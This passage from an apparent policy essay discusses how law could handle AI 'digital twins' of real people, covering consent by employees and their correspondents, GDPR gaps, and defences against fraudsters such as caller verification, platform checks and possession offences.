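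The stranger's own twin is a surprisingly difficult case because he may have only a transcript and a general-purpose language model. The transcript alone doesn't simulate anyone, and the model wasn't created to simulate her. A court could reasonably decide that the two together are a digital twin, but the long title would be easier to apply, since it depends on what software uses the data for.

The long title is also too narrow to cover all deepfakes. Onwurah's briefing says the bill would cover them, but a fake video of the manager's face doesn't necessarily model her preferences or behaviour.

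A definition based on a system's purpose and its link to a named or identifiable person would probably handle these cases better than one based on preferences. It could cover systems built to answer, write or choose as a particular person would, and leave ordinary sales records to existing data protection law. It would still be unclear whether the definition covers a program like VISTA, which predicts a respondent's answers from 32 numbers but isn't presented as that person.

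### Who can consent for an employee's replica

An employer has a direct interest in getting consent and considerable power over the person who gives it. The former employee of the Shandong gaming company agreed to the AI stand-in, but the legal position would be much less clear if a company made one without asking.

China Services Info reports that lawyers and scholars in China see a gap in existing law on replicas built with tools such as Colleague Skill. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University says the subject spans labour, intellectual property and digital governance law, and that employers and employees should settle ownership in their contracts. Chen also says it is not entirely reasonable for companies to require employees to package their experience into transferable AI systems.

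European regulators doubt that employees can usually give their employers free consent, because someone who needs a job may sign whatever contract the employer proposes.

Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, says a company may own the data that an employee's work produces, but not necessarily the broader abilities that the person has built up over years. Zhang suggests that the law may need to give the worker a share if the company keeps profiting from a system based on those abilities.

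A digital twin makes this distinction hard to apply. Every invoice the finance manager approved is a company record, but a model trained on thousands of them might reproduce the judgement she brought to the job. Paying her a share would also be hard, because someone would have to measure how much of the system's value came from her.

The report describes a debate but no lawsuit or court ruling over an employee's replica. A California law already addresses part of the problem for voices and visual likenesses. Under that law, a contract clause that lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if the clause doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and the person negotiated without a lawyer or union representation. California passed the law mainly in response to actors' concerns, and it wouldn't cover a text-based stand-in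 for an HR specialist.

### The other half of every conversation

A person who freely agrees to a digital twin can't consent for the people who wrote to them. In the Personal Imitation Game study, about 61% of the messages the lead author supplied came from other people.

A twin of the manager that searches her old messages may repeat something a colleague told her in confidence, such as the reason for an absence. Someone could also use those messages to build a twin of the colleague, because they include the colleague's half of every exchange.

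Onwurah's bill would require consent from the person the twin represents, so it would protect the colleague from the second use but not clearly from the first. The GDPR covers both, since the colleague's messages are the colleague's personal data. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person normally has to inform them within a month, with an exception if this would take disproportionate effort. A company whose archive includes messages from thousands of correspondents would probably try to rely on that exception.

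The GDPR also doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. That could exempt someone who uses old chats to build a private replica of a former partner, as people did after Colleague Skill became popular. This gap seems to me more serious than the missing notice to a business contact, because the former partner may have had a good reason to stop talking to that person.

The exemption for people who have died also affects the living. China Services Info describes a student who built an AI version of his late father from the father's messages and voice recordings. The student says it helped him and his mother grieve. But messages between parents and children usually mention other relatives, and a relative who found the replica upsetting would have no say under a rule that required consent only from the person represented.

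A practical compromise would be to train a twin only on the consenting person's own messages and delete everyone else's. This would protect the other people better but make the twin worse, because a reply such as "yes, but not before Friday" means little without the message it answers. Replacing the other person's message with a brief description would keep some of the context and hide their words.

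### If the attacker gives no notice

The obvious objection to all these rules is that the stranger will ignore them. Someone willing to commit fraud won't be deterred by a duty to explain why they are processing someone's data.

This is a good objection to relying on disclosure rules to prevent fraud, but companies and employers hold far more data than the stranger does, and many of them will follow a rule if breaking it is expensive. Protection against the stranger would have to come from other people.

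**Duties on platforms and model providers.** An app store could require budgeting chatbots to state what they do with conversations, and could check some of the chatbots. A company that runs a language model for others could look for instructions that combine a public task with a hidden one. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights supports the general idea in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), arguing that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm.

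The stranger can avoid some of these checks by running an open model on his own computer. He still needs a way to reach the manager, so checks on app stores and websites may catch more than checks on models. But a provider that reads every conversation to find covert profiling collects the same kind of data that the rules are meant to protect.

**Verification of callers.** If the colleague always confirms payment requests by calling the manager on a known number, it doesn't matter how well the stranger imitates her. The colleague doesn't have to recognise a fake voice or even know that a twin exists. This makes verification the most dependable of the replies, and a company can adopt it without a new law. It works less well when the stranger uses the twin to persuade the manager herself, unless the company also requires a second person to approve payments to new accounts.

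If nearly all honest chatbots give a clear notice, people have more reason to be wary of those that don't. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 chatbots are malicious and none of the 10 gives a notice. If 10% of the honest chatbots give one, about 1% of the chatbots without a notice are malicious, so a missing notice is very weak evidence of malice. That share rises to about 9% if 90% of the honest chatbots give a notice, and to about half if 99% do.

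But the stranger can also copy an honest notice. If all ten malicious chatbots do this, the manager can no longer identify any of them by a missing notice, and the false notice may make the manager more trusting. A notice is useful evidence only if it is hard to fake. For example, an app store could check the operator's identity and display it where the chatbot can't alter it. That would prove who runs the chatbot, but not that the operator is telling the truth about its purpose.

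**Liability for possessing a twin.** A law could make it an offence to hold a model of someone without their consent, so that the police could act before a fraud took place. The Fraud Act 2006 already does something similar in England and Wales by making it an offence to possess an article for use in fraud, including a program or electronic data. The stranger's transcript and twin would qualify if prosecutors could prove that he meant to use them for fraud.

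A new offence would therefore add most in cases where nobody can prove fraud, such as a model used to harass a former partner or to predict which employees might join a union. Almost everyone has years of messages from friends on their phone and access to a language model that could imitate those friends, so having both can't be the offence. The law would have to require evidence that someone had used them to simulate a particular person, and a twin that exists only in a prompt may leave very little trace of that use.
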